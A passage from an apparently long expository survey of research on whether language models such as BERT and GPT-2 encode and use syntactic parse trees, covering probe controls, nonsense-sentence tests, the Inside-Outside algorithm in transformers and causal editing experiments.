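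This measure is the uncertainty that remains after using the best probe in the family. It is the same as Pimentel and colleagues' measure if the family contains every possible function. If the family is limited to linear classifiers, a hidden state can hold more usable information than the text it came from.

Conditional probing trains one probe on the word's context-free vector alone and another on that vector together with the hidden state, then measures how much better the second probe does. On ELMo, the first layer adds 1.00 bit of information about the type of link a word has to its head, and the second layer adds 0.87 bits, both relative to the context-free vector. So a simple classifier can get information about the link from these layers that it can't get from the word alone.

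Voita and Titov address the worry about memorising differently in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that memorises many exceptions takes more bits to describe, so memorising worsens its score.

These replies leave the mathematics of the objection intact, but they change the question to whether a simple function can read the syntax. Hewitt and Manning's claim was already of this kind, since they proposed a particular function, squared distance after a linear map. The choice of function is then part of the finding, and theirs isn't clearly the best one. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* keeps the same number of adjustable entries but changes the squared distance to

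$$2 - 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

The number $\sigma$ sets how quickly the distance levels off. On multilingual BERT, the new distance raised UUAS in all six languages tested, including from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. It cannot exceed 2, so it works well for deciding which words are linked but poorly for distinguishing words that are far apart from words that are very far apart. In English, the correlation with the true distances fell from 0.74 to 0.72.

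### Nonsense with good grammar

A simple probe can still use meaning. In "The cat chased mice", knowing what cats do to mice is almost enough to guess the subject and object. Linguists separate grammar from meaning with sentences like Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but senseless. If a probe relies only on grammar, it should do as well on nonsense sentences like this as on ordinary ones. Another option is to train models on artificial grammars.

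In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Maudslay and Cotterell made such sentences with invented words, like those in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". From a database of one-syllable English pseudowords, they took a subset that another researcher had checked for plausibility and added regular endings for plurals, verb forms and so on. They swapped these words into the test sentences of an English web treebank wherever the grammatical category matched. The procedure would turn "The keys to the cabinet rust" into something like "The glabs to the trone splink". The tree and the words that carry most of the grammar, like "the" and "to", stay the same.

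They tested the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. For each model, they trained the structural probe and the perceptron probe on ordinary sentences. The perceptron probe computes distances with the same formula as the structural probe, but it is trained to predict the correct spanning tree rather than each distance.

With the perceptron probe, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. All three still beat the baselines, and BERT scored 20.4 points higher than the one that combined fastText vectors with word positions. That baseline contains no information about the surrounding words, so BERT's lead must come from context.

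The structural probe did worse, as measured by the correlation between its distances and the true ones. The main baseline ignores the words and outputs a typical tree for the sentence's length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 scored by a baseline that links each word to the next.

Both probes clearly benefit from meaning on normal text. It is harder to judge the models by how much worse the probes did on nonsense. BERT had never seen these pseudowords, so its hidden states may have been worse than usual, and the probes had never seen hidden states like them. Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about what BERT knows. They would have preferred to train the probes on nonsense too, but didn't have enough pseudowords.

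They also warn that even a near-perfect score would not prove much, because these trees leave out much of grammar. If the links have no direction or type, a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees, some far more common than others. Adding directions and types raises the number to over a billion.

Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with real words from elsewhere in the same treebank, rather than with pseudowords. Each replacement must have appeared in the treebank with the same kind of link to its head and the same kinds of dependents. Rules for each language then fix details such as articles, so "an apple" becomes "a bicycle" rather than "an bicycle". The treebanks cover Arabic, English, French, German and Russian. In a small check, native speakers rated 78% of the English sentences, 73%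 of the German and 87% of the French as grammatical, compared with 36%, 10% and 0% for an earlier method.

Probe scores again fell but kept most of their value, and Arps and colleagues conclude that the probe learns syntax independently of meaning. That seems too strong, because a method that links each word to its neighbour would keep its whole score on these sentences. The share of the score that remains is therefore weaker evidence than the probe's lead over such a baseline. The drop was also larger for finding links than for naming their type, and larger for left-to-right models than for masked models like BERT.

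### 80,000 controlled sentences

Nonsense words remove cues from meaning but leave distance untouched. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, four of the Polar Probe's five authors tested distance and depth separately. They trained the structural and Polar probes on English web text, using layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, then tested them on about 80,000 sentences generated from templates. There were three main constructions, each with one to three levels of nesting:

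- Prepositional phrases: "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves"
- Centre-embedding: "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves"
- Right-branching: "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves"

They scored only the link between a subject and its verb. Another set of sentences used adverbs to separate the two without adding a noun, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". At a distance of three words, accuracy had already fallen by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Polar Probe lost accuracy more slowly than the structural probe, perhaps because it also had to learn the types of links.

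Depth affects the probes' accuracy separately from distance. In centre-embedded sentences, the innermost subject and verb are always next to each other, yet the probes found that link less often as nesting increased. But within one such sentence, the probes did better on the inner links than on the outer ones, even though the inner links are deeper, so distance seems to matter more. On natural text, the probes did about as well on links ten levels down the tree as raw hidden states did without a probe.

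Intervening nouns cause errors even in short sentences. In this one, the probe tends to attach both "keys" and "cabinet" to the verb:

> The keys to the cabinet are big.

A tree can't contain both that extra link and the correct one between "keys" and "cabinet", because the three would form a loop. The probe also tends to lose the link between "to" and "cabinet". BERT-large makes this mistake less often than the two decoder models, possibly because its attention runs in both directions.

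The Polar Probe made more errors when the intervening noun agreed in number with the verb, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", than when only the subject did, as in "The mice by the cat move". So the probe apparently uses number as a cue, which is at least grammatical information. Putting the verb in the wrong form increased the errors further.

The predictability of the words made little difference to how well the probes did, even though probes do worse on nonsense sentences, which are full of unpredictable words. These results are compatible because an unexpected word in an ordinary sentence still has a meaning that fits some neighbours better than others. Randomly chosen words remove those differences in fit throughout the sentence.

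Despite these errors, the probes generally did much better than both raw hidden states and a word-order baseline. The researchers suggest that the bias towards nearby words comes partly from training, because most links in ordinary text are short. The models may also encode syntax in a way no linear map can recover, or fail to encode some of it.

### From grammar back to hidden states

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the direction of prediction. They use ridge regression to predict the hidden state from a list of known features of each word, which they call an encoding probe. They measure the unexplained variance, the fraction of the variation in the hidden states that the regression misses. Then they remove one group of features, refit, and see how much that fraction rises.

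Suppose all the features together leave 50% of the variation unexplained, and leaving out syntax raises this to 53%. Then syntax accounts for three percentage points that the other features can't, even if some of them correlate with it. An ordinary probe doesn't measure this. In a speech model tuned to identify speakers, for example, a probe could still read speech sounds from the top layers, although those sounds accounted for almost none of the variation there.

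For BERT-base, Shen and colleagues used fastText vectors to represent the words. Removing the syntactic features increased the unexplained variance even with the word vectors in place, so word identity alone can't explain all the syntax in the hidden states. At every layer, removing the word vectors increased the unexplained variance more than removing the syntactic features did.

This doesn't establish how large syntax's share is. The word vectors have 100 dimensions, and the syntactic features are a smaller set. Larger sets tend to explain more. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors to 25 dimensions in a speech model, the vectors' contribution fell to about 57% of its original size. The syntactic features also included the word's position and the length of the sentence, along with part of speech, type of link and depth in the tree. BERT receives position as part of its input,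 so some of the "syntactic" share may be word order. The features include no distances between words, so the result is better evidence for syntactic information in general than for the tree that Hewitt and Manning described.

### What survives

The controls support a narrower claim than BERT-large's UUAS of 82.5% suggests. A simple map can recover more of the tree from BERT's hidden states than word identity, word order and typical sentence shapes account for, even when most of the words are nonsense. The evidence is weaker for decoder models, whose probes lost more accuracy on nonsense sentences and more often attached the wrong noun to the verb. The probes do not isolate a tree that is independent of meaning and distance in any of these models.

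The models may still encode such a tree. "Cabinet" could be the probe's mistake, learned from text in which a nearby word is usually the right answer. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* recommends training probes on controlled sentences with links between distant words. But if those sentences come from templates, a probe could succeed by learning that the second word is always the subject and the last is always the verb. It would also have to succeed on constructions missing from its training before we could conclude that the model encodes the tree.

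## Can a transformer compute a parse, and does training lead it to one?

Researchers can generate as many sentences as they want from a probabilistic grammar, each with a known tree, and parse them with a standard algorithm. They can then check whether a transformer is large enough to run that algorithm, and whether training on the generated sentences leads it to compute something similar. This is harder to check with real text, because nobody has a complete grammar of English to compare a model with.

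### Grammars that generate sentences

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for rewriting symbols, such as "sentence → noun phrase + verb phrase" and "noun → cat". To generate a sentence, we start from one root symbol and apply rules until only words remain. The record of the rules applied is a constituency tree. "Context-free" means that a rule can apply to its symbol regardless of what surrounds it.

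A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) also assigns each rule a probability, which determines the probability of every sentence. According to *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025), PCFGs can model complex dependencies over unbounded distances, unlike simpler generators such as Markov processes.

A small PCFG has one symbol, A, and one word, "a". A becomes A A with probability 0.4 and "a" with probability 0.6. The string "a a a" then has two trees, because the first two words can form a phrase or the last two can. Each tree uses the first rule twice and the second rule three times, so each has probability 0.4² × 0.6³, or 0.03456. The string's probability is their sum, 0.06912.

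Listing every possible parse tree becomes impractical as sentences get longer. A 25-word sentence has about 1.3 trillion trees with two branches at every node. The Inside-Outside algorithm instead works with spans, or stretches of consecutive words, and the same sentence has only 325 of these. It uses dynamic programming, which means it solves each small problem once and reuses the stored answer in larger ones.

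The inside value $\alpha(A,i,j)$ is the probability that symbol $A$ generates exactly the words from $i$ to $j$. For one word it is the probability of the rule $A \to w_i$. For a longer span, the algorithm adds up every way of splitting it in two:

$$\alpha(A,i,j)=\sum_{B,C}\sum_{k=i}^{j-1} P(A\to BC)\,\alpha(B,i,k)\,\alpha(C,k+1,j)$$

In "a a a", each word has inside value 0.6, and each two-word span has inside value 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144. The whole string can be split in two ways, so its inside value is 0.4 × (0.6 × 0.144 + 0.144 × 0.6) = 0.06912, which agrees with the sum over trees.

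The outside value $\beta(A,i,j)$ covers the rest of the sentence. It is the probability of generating all the words before $i$ and after $j$, with a single $A$ in the gap. It equals 1 for the root symbol over the whole sentence, and the algorithm works downwards from there:

$$\beta(A,i,j)=\sum_{B,C}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{i-1}P(B\to CA)\,\alpha(C,k,i-1)\,\beta(B,k,j)+\sum_{k=j+1}^{L}P(B\to AC)\,\alpha(C,j+1,k)\,\beta(B,i,k)\Big]$$

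The two inner sums cover the cases where $A$ is the right half of a larger phrase and where it is the left half. Words 1–2 of "a a a" can only be the left half of the whole string, so their outside value is 0.4 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.24.

Multiplying the inside and outside values gives the joint probability of the sentence and the phrase, here 0.144 × 0.24 = 0.03456. Dividing by the sentence's probability, 0.06912, gives the posterior probability that words 1–2 form a phrase. It is one half because one of two equally likely trees contains the phrase. A parser can then choose the tree whose spans have the highest total probability.

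### Fitting the algorithm into a transformer

*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) proved that a transformer's weights can be set so that it runs Inside-Outside exactly, for any PCFG and any fixed maximum sentence length. Each position stores the inside values of the spans that start or end there. The first layer computes these values for spans of two words, the next layer for spans of three, up to the whole sentence. A similar number of layers then computes the outside values, from long spans to short ones.

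The recursion suits attention well. In every product in the inside formula, one factor belongs to a span that starts at $i$ and the other to a span that ends at $j$. Position $i$ already stores the first and position $j$ the second. An attention score is also a sum of products of numbers from two positions, so with the rule probabilities in the query matrix, the score between $i$ and $j$ is the new inside value. In the example, the score between positions 1 and 3 would come out as 0.06912. Information about position cancels the scores for all other pairs. (The construction replaces the softmax with a simpler function that sets negative scores to zero, since a softmax would rescale the values.)

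Each head produces one score per pair of positions, so the construction needs a separate head for every symbol in the grammar. The English PCFG that Zhao and colleagues used, learned from the Penn Treebank, has 1,600 symbols. For 25-word sentences, an exact version needs 1,600 heads per layer, about 50 layers and hidden states of 80,000 numbers. BERT has 12 heads per layer, 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers.

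But most of the symbols are rare, so Zhao and colleagues kept only the most frequent phrase symbols, along with 45 symbols for word categories. They then used correlations between the phrase symbols to compress those symbols' values further. The table gives F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of true phrases found. It also gives perplexity. A perplexity of 10, for example, means that filling in a blank is roughly as hard as choosing among 10 equally likely words.

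| Phrase symbols | Heads per layer | Sentence F1 (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,600 | 78.8 | 50.8 |
| 20 most frequent | 20 | 71.9 | 55.2 |
| The same 20, compressed | 15 | 71.3 | 55.5 |
| The same 20, compressed | 10 | 65.3 | 57.1 |
| 10 most frequent | 10 | 60.3 | 59.6 |

With 15 heads the algorithm still scores above 70% when averaged by sentence, while a baseline that always branches to the right stays under 40%. Counting phrases over the whole test set instead gives the algorithm 68.2%. This answers the objection about the number of heads, but the number of layers is still a problem because the smaller version needs about 51 of them for a 25-word sentence. The scores also come from running the approximate algorithm directly, so they show what weights set by hand could achieve, not what a trained model does.

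### Why word prediction might teach parsing

Zhao and colleagues also proved that Inside-Outside reaches the lowest possible loss on masked-word prediction if a PCFG generated the text. This is because the outside value at a blank depends only on the other words, so it gives the weight of each word category there.

Suppose the outside values at a blank are 0.03 for a noun and 0.01 for a verb, and the grammar generates "rust" for 10% of nouns and 50% of verbs. "Rust" then gets 0.03 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.008. The total for all possible words is 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04, so the true probability of "rust" under the grammar is 0.008 / 0.04 = 0.2. No other prediction can do better on average.

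To test whether training leads a model towards the Inside-Outside algorithm, Zhao and colleagues trained RoBERTa models of several sizes on 10 million sentences generated from the English PCFG. These sentences carry little meaning, so probes on the models can't rely much on it, as the tests with invented words had suggested probes might. A linear probe recovered constituency trees from the 12-layer model with a sentence F1 of 71.3% on generated text, compared with 81.6% for Inside-Outside. On real sentences from the Penn Treebank, the probe scored 69.3%, or 64.3% when it, like the model, was trained only on generated text.

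These scores seem less impressive given that most phrases are short, so local information is enough to score fairly well. In the same study, a small neural probe given only the input vectors of three adjacent words reached 62.7% on generated text, while the same kind of probe on the model's best layer reached 73.7%.

Zhao and colleagues therefore also probed for the span probabilities that Inside-Outside computes. The probe read the last-layer hidden states of a span's first and last words and predicted the span's probability, scaled by the largest span probability in the sentence. The control task replaced these targets with a random number for each pair of first and last words. The table shows the correlations between predicted and correct values on Penn Treebank sentences.

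| Words in span | Linear probe | Its control | Neural probe | Its control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

The evidence is good for short spans but weak for long ones. For ten-word spans, the linear probe did better on random numbers than on the real probabilities. The neural probe still did slightly better on the real probabilities, but most long spans have probabilities near zero, and it ranked them poorly (a rank correlation of 0.43).

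The trained models also can't be following the construction step by step. With three layers, the construction would only reach spans of four words. Yet for ten-word spans, the neural probe did nearly as well on a trained model with three layers (0.75) as on one with twelve (0.77). The models may approximate the span probabilities in fewer layers, or the probe may pick up something that correlates with them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism could be far from Inside-Outside. They found that attention reached further in later layers, as the construction would suggest, but heads within one layer covered many different distances.

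### Grammars too hard for shortcuts

English PCFGs may be too easy to learn to be an informative test. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found that a GPT-2 model with only about 100,000 parameters could learn one with good accuracy. The grammar's sentences averaged 28 tokens, and neighbouring words were often enough to identify the phrase they belonged to.

They designed grammars without these conveniences. The hardest have seven levels, with the root at the top and only three symbols at each level below it. Each symbol expands into two or three symbols of the next level. The symbols at the bottom level are the digits 1, 2 and 3, and the resulting strings are typically a few hundred digits long. In one example grammar, "1 2" can be a complete phrase of one type or the start of "1 2 1", a phrase of another type. Telling which requires looking at the surrounding phrases,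 whose boundaries are just as unclear.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 (12 layers, 12 heads) to predict the next digit. The training data was 4.9 billion tokens of fresh strings, without their parse trees. Given the first 50 digits of a new string, the models could usually complete it without breaking any of the grammar's rules. Memorisation can't explain this, because the hardest grammar probably has more than $10^{80}$ strings. On that grammar, the best variant's predictions were very close to the true probabilities, with an average KL divergence (a measure of the gap between two distributions) of 0.00043 per digit.

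When Allen-Zhu and Li randomly altered some digits in the prefix, however, models trained on clean strings gave a valid continuation only about 30% of the time. Training on data that included strings with errors raised this to between 60% and 82%, depending on the type of error.

They then probed the last layer for each digit's ancestors in the tree, meaning the phrases that contain it at each level. The probe was linear but could combine hidden states from the whole string. These are the results for the hardest grammar:

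| Model | KL divergence | Lowest phrases (%) | Middle level (%) | Just below the root (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, absolute positions | 0.00455 | 100 | 94.3 | 85.9 |
| GPT-2, relative positions | 0.00043 | 100 | 94.8 | 93.5 |
| GPT-2, fixed uniform attention | 0.00112 | 100 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa | – | 100 | 96.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2, random weights | – | 71.3 | 44.6 | 68.6 |

"Absolute" means that attention uses each token's position in the text, and "relative" means that it uses the distance between tokens. DeBERTa is a newer variant of BERT, trained here on masked digits.

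The hidden states at a phrase's last digit and that digit's immediate neighbours were enough to identify the phrase. This matters because dynamic programming has to store the results for smaller phrases somewhere. Suppose phrase B ends at position $i$, phrase C runs from there to position $j$, and a rule combines B and C into A. To record A at position $j$, the model needs the result for B, stored at position $i$. A model that parses this way should therefore attend from the end of one phrase to the end of the one before it.

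Allen-Zhu and Li found this pattern. They first subtracted the average attention at each distance, because neighbouring phrase ends are close together and attention favours close tokens. The remaining attention was strongest between the ends of adjacent phrases, including phrases at different levels. They took this as strong evidence that the models largely mimic dynamic programming, although they said identifying one specific version is nearly impossible. Even for a known grammar, exponentially many orders of computation give the same result.

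The model in the third row of the table complicates this interpretation, because each of its heads gives equal weight to a fixed number of preceding tokens, whatever they are, and so can't attend selectively to the ends of phrases. The probe still read the tree from this model as accurately as from the best one. Selective attention seems to improve the predictions, since the KL divergence is 0.00043 with it and 0.00112 without. But the probe can read the tree without selective attention, so the probe results and the attention patterns aren't both evidence of one necessary mechanism. The journal version, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025), describes the finding more cautiously, as attention that aligns closely with the flow of information in such algorithms.

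Success on new strings from the same grammar also doesn't establish a general parsing ability. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) cites Delétang and colleagues (2023) as finding that, on a different set of tasks, transformers couldn't reliably learn any pattern too complex for regular grammars, a simpler class.

### Text that no grammar generated

Zhao and colleagues suggest that their theorem could explain why probes find trees in ordinary language models. But the theorem concerns only the predictions of an ideal model, and different computations can produce the same predictions, even for text from a PCFG.

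Training also need not lead a model to the optimal algorithm. According to the theorem, Inside-Outside is optimal for predicting masked digits, but after DeBERTa was trained on this task, its hidden states encoded the top of the tree only a little better than those of a model with random weights. Allen-Zhu and Li think a model can usually fill in a missing digit by matching patterns in the 20 or so digits around it. If so, computing the rest of the tree would improve the loss too little for the model to learn to do it.

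The theorem doesn't apply to real text. In a PCFG, the choice of a word depends only on its category. If "mice" and "contracts" are both plural nouns, a simple grammar makes "mice" no more likely after "The cat chased" than after "The lawyer drafted". In English it is more likely, and a good model has to use that, so Inside-Outside is no longer the best predictor. Finer categories capture some of these preferences, but the grammar with 1,600 symbols parses Penn Treebank sentences with an F1 of only 79%, even when the algorithm runs exactly.

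Parsing might still be useful to a model of English as one part of a larger computation. Settling this requires evidence about whether models tend to learn parsing when a simpler rule would also work.

### Trees without built-in trees

Linguists have long used English questions to test for such a preference. To turn "My walrus does move" into a question, we move "does" to the front. When a sentence has two auxiliary verbs, the rule could be to move the main clause's auxiliary, which requires knowing the structure, or to move the first one. For "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the structural (hierarchical) rule gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?", and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

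Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic English questions for which both rules give the same answer, then tested them on cases where the rules differ. They repeated this for German questions, passives, changes of tense and subject-verb agreement, and compared five training objectives. Only models trained on language modelling, which means predicting every token from the ones before it, generalised well on all five tasks. On English questions, these models produced the right auxiliary about 75% of the time, averaged over five training runs, and some runs reached 100%. Models trained only to produce the question from the statement usually failed.

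So predicting the whole text seems to favour the structural rule. Ahuja and colleagues propose that a hierarchical grammar is the simplest explanation of all the words together, even if the linear rule is simpler for one verb. To test this, they wrote grammars for the agreement task, in which a verb has to match its subject in sentences like "my zebra by the yaks swims". They scored each grammar by its posterior probability:

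$$p(G \mid D) \propto p(D \mid G)\,p(G)$$

$p(D \mid G)$ is how well grammar $G$ fits the data $D$, and $p(G)$ is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules. These are the logarithms of the scores, where closer to zero is better:

| Grammar | 120 sentence types | 12 sentence types |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: verb agrees with its subject | −1006 | −203 |
| Linear: verb agrees with the latest noun | −1235 | −220 |
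| Any word category can follow any other | −2355 | −172 |
| List of memorised sentence types | −5141 | −311 |

The hierarchical grammar scores best on the varied data, and transformers trained on that data followed the hierarchical rule almost every time. On the data with only 12 types, the hierarchical grammar scores worse than the grammar with no structure, and the transformers showed no preference between the two rules. Both datasets had 50,000 sentences, so the difference came from variety, not quantity. However, this is a correlation across two datasets, and Ahuja and colleagues don't claim that the transformers internally learn the grammar.

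The hierarchical and linear rules can coexist in a model during training. Partway through training on English questions, a model that followed the hierarchical rule in 30% of test cases contained one subset of attention heads that followed it every time and another that never did. Ahuja and colleagues found these subsets by switching off the other heads without changing any weights. They couldn't find them in networks with random weights, so the search probably didn't create them. Both subsets remained detectable through most of training, even as the whole model moved towards the hierarchical rule. When the researchers added 10,000 unambiguous examples to the data, they no longer found the linear subset.

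There is some evidence that real text creates the same preference. Ahuja and colleagues cite Mueller and Linzen (2023), who trained transformers on ordinary text and then tested them on ambiguous data like this. The models developed a hierarchical preference from either Wikipedia or speech addressed to children, but needed orders of magnitude less data when it was speech. Preferring the right auxiliary falls well short of computing a full parse, but it shows that a transformer can learn some sensitivity to structure from text alone.

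### Watching structure appear

Researchers can also follow a model through its training on real text. Ahuja and colleagues report that Angelica Chen and colleagues (2024) found that attention patterns matching syntax appeared in masked language models together with sudden drops in the loss, and that other linguistic abilities followed.

Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, looked for a similar change in Pythia-410M, a GPT-style model with checkpoints saved throughout its training. For pairs of sentences such as "She can swim" and "Can she swim?", they averaged the last layer's hidden states over each sentence and measured the distance between the two averages. The distance grew throughout training and rose sharply around step 64,000, well after most of the improvement in word prediction. They interpret the sharp rise as a phase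 transition in the model's sensitivity to structure.

That seems premature. The measure is a raw distance, which would also grow if all the hidden states became longer, and many of the pairs differ in wording as well as structure (a passive adds "was" and "by"). A control with sentence pairs that differ in meaning but not in grammar would help. Chen and colleagues also found that the vectors from original to transformed sentence formed clearer clusters by type of transformation as training went on. This is better evidence because uniform growth wouldn't separate the clusters, although the added words still could.

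In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to carry out these transformations on request. It got 96.4% of single transformations exactly right. For two in a row, it got 82.7% right when given the result of the first step, and none without it. On combinations missing from its fine-tuning data, it got only 4.9% right, even when given the result of the first step. The fine-tuning set had only about 23,000 pairs, so more data might change this. But a model that had learned each transformation as a general operation on sentence structure should have done much better on the new combinations.

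## Does the model use the tree when it predicts words?

Researchers test whether the tree in a model's hidden states affects the words it predicts by editing those states until the probe decodes a different parse, then checking whether the predictions change to fit that parse. Only 19% of the studies in Graichen and colleagues' review intervene on a model in any way. The experiments closest to the original parse-tree finding used BERT and GPT-2.

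### A blank with two parses

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, gave BERT-large sentences like this one:

> The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling.

If "the boy and the dog" form one phrase, the blank needs "were". If "the dog" begins a new clause, it needs "was". English allows both, so an edit can switch between two legitimate parses instead of forcing an error. The experiment goes as follows:

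1. Train a probe on parsed sentences in the usual way, then freeze it.
2. Run the ambiguous sentence through BERT up to some layer and save the hidden states.
3. Pick one of the two parses and compute the probe's loss for it.
4. Adjust the hidden states by gradient descent to reduce the loss, leaving the probe and BERT's weights alone.
5. When the loss stops improving, run the edited hidden states through the remaining layers and compare the probabilities of singular and plural verbs.

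For the structural probe, step 4 has a simple form. If the predicted squared distance between words $i$ and $j$ is too small, a step of size $\eta$ changes the first hidden state to

$$h_i + 2\eta\, B^\top B\,(h_i - h_j)$$

and moves $h_j$ by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the distance is too large, the signs flip and the words move together. Suppose $B$ reads a single number per word, the two words are at 0 and 1, and the chosen parse calls for a squared distance of 4. With $\eta = 0.1$ and only the second word moving, each step multiplies its position by 1.2. After four steps it is at 2.07, and the squared distance has gone from 1 to 4.3.

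Tucker and colleagues tested 243 sentences of this kind and compared the probabilities of five candidate words, including "was" and "were". A second set had 60 sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran". If the blank is filled with an adverb such as "immediately", the vet ran, but if it is filled with a noun or pronoun such as "she", the dog scratched the vet.

The predictions changed as expected in both sets. With a three-layer neural network as the distance probe, editing towards the "were" parse gave plural verbs a higher probability than editing towards the "was" parse, at layers 4 to 21 of BERT's 24. In the second set, editing towards the adverb parse gave adverbs a higher probability than editing towards the other parse, at layers 5 to 19. Comparing two edits is a better test than comparing an edited model with the original, because both edits disturb the hidden states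 and only the target tree differs.

The original linear probe also worked, but less well than the deeper ones. Tucker and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt the usual preference for simple probes. But a flexible probe also gives the editing procedure more ways to change the hidden states, including features that only correlate with a parse. In the first set, for example, marking the subject as plural would produce "were" without changing the structure. The second set doesn't depend on agreement, so its results are harder to explain this way.

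Edits based on the depth probe had no consistent effect, although that probe also scored well on ordinary sentences. No probe's edits steered the answers of a version of BERT trained further to answer questions. One test sentence was "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the politician", followed by "Who was desperate?" The edits changed the tree that the probe read, but the answer depended more on which layer was edited than on which parse the edit favored. This version of BERT may have stopped using the tree, or it may use it in a form that these edits don't reach.

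### Moving a verb into a relative clause

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, edited one fact about a sentence's structure instead of its whole tree. Their test sentences looked like this:

> The skater the officers love ___ happy.

The blank is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so the verb should be "is", to agree with "skater". A model that placed the blank inside the clause should lean towards "are", to agree with "officers".

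Their method, AlterRep, first trains a linear classifier to tell words inside relative clauses from words outside them. It removes the direction that the classifier uses, trains another classifier on what remains, and continues until it has eight perpendicular directions $w_1, \dots, w_8$, each of length one. The hidden state $h$ at the blank then splits into the part along these directions and the rest, $h^N$. Two edited versions give the blank a strong signal of being inside or outside a clause:

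$$h^{\text{in}} = h^N + \alpha\sum_k |w_k \cdot h|\, w_k, \qquad h^{\text{out}} = h^N - \alpha\sum_k |w_k \cdot h|\, w_k$$

Suppose $w_1 \cdot h$ is −0.5, which indicates "outside". With $\alpha = 4$, the value in the main experiments, the first edit changes the product to 2 and the second changes it to −2.

If the eight directions encoded singular and plural, the edit would change the verb directly. To avoid this, Ravfogel and colleagues trained the classifiers only on sentences with past-tense verbs, which don't show number in English except in "was" and "were". They also used matched sentences such as "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", where "book" is inside a relative clause only in the first.

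BERT-base originally gave the wrong verb a probability of about 8%, counting only "is" and "are". Placing the blank inside the clause raised that probability by as much as 14 percentage points, at layer 7 of 12. Placing it more firmly outside lowered the probability by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error. Since 8% left little room for improvement, Ravfogel and colleagues also looked separately at the sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb. The wrong verb's probability fell by up to 16 points in those sentences. Some of that drop could be regression to the mean, since almost any disturbance tends to help when the sentences are chosen because BERT got them wrong.

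The controls make the 14-point increase more convincing. The same edits had no significant effect when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, or when the sentence had no relative clause. Edits along random directions produced only very small changes, which didn't fit the predictions. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, so BERT seems to mark words inside different types of relative clause in partly the same way.

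A classifier could read the clause boundary accurately at every layer, but the edits affected agreement in the predicted way only at layers 5 to 8 in BERT-base and layers 12 to 17 of the 24 in BERT-large.

I think this is the best evidence that a language model uses part of a parse. But it covers only one boundary, and the edit made the signal four times as strong as usual, so the ordinary signal may contribute less than the 14 points measured in BERT.

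### Incomplete parses in GPT-2

GPT-2 has a problem that BERT doesn't, because later words can change the parse but not the hidden states of earlier words:

> Even though the band left the party went on.

Up to "party", it looks as though the band left the party. The word "went" shows that "the party" is the subject of a new clause.

Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, found that the structural probe still recovers the right tree. Before "went" appears, the probe links "party" to "left". The hidden state for "went" is then closer to that for "party" than the one for "left" is. For example, if the squared distances are 1.5 for left–party, 1.2 for left–went and 1 for went–party, the minimum spanning tree drops the old link and connects both words to "went". GPT-2 can therefore change the tree through the position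 of the new word's hidden state, without changing the hidden states of earlier words.

A spanning tree always connects every word, so it can't represent a parse whose main verb hasn't appeared yet. Eisape and colleagues therefore built probes that imitate a shift-reduce parser, which keeps a stack of partial trees. At each step, the parser either links the top two trees, in either direction, or moves on to the next word. After "the band left the party", it can link "left" to "party" immediately or read the next word first.

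The study tested three probes. One derives the parser's choices from tree distances and depths. Another gives the hidden states of the top two words on the stack to a small neural network. The third uses all the earlier words instead of a stack. For each probe, the study shifted GPT-2's hidden states towards one parse or the other before the next word and measured how this changed the probability of the continuation "went on".

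Only the probe that combined a stack with a neural network steered GPT-2 as predicted, in both the smallest and the largest versions and at several layers. The probe based on tree distances didn't steer the model as predicted, so this experiment gives no evidence that the geometry Hewitt and Manning found affects GPT-2's output.

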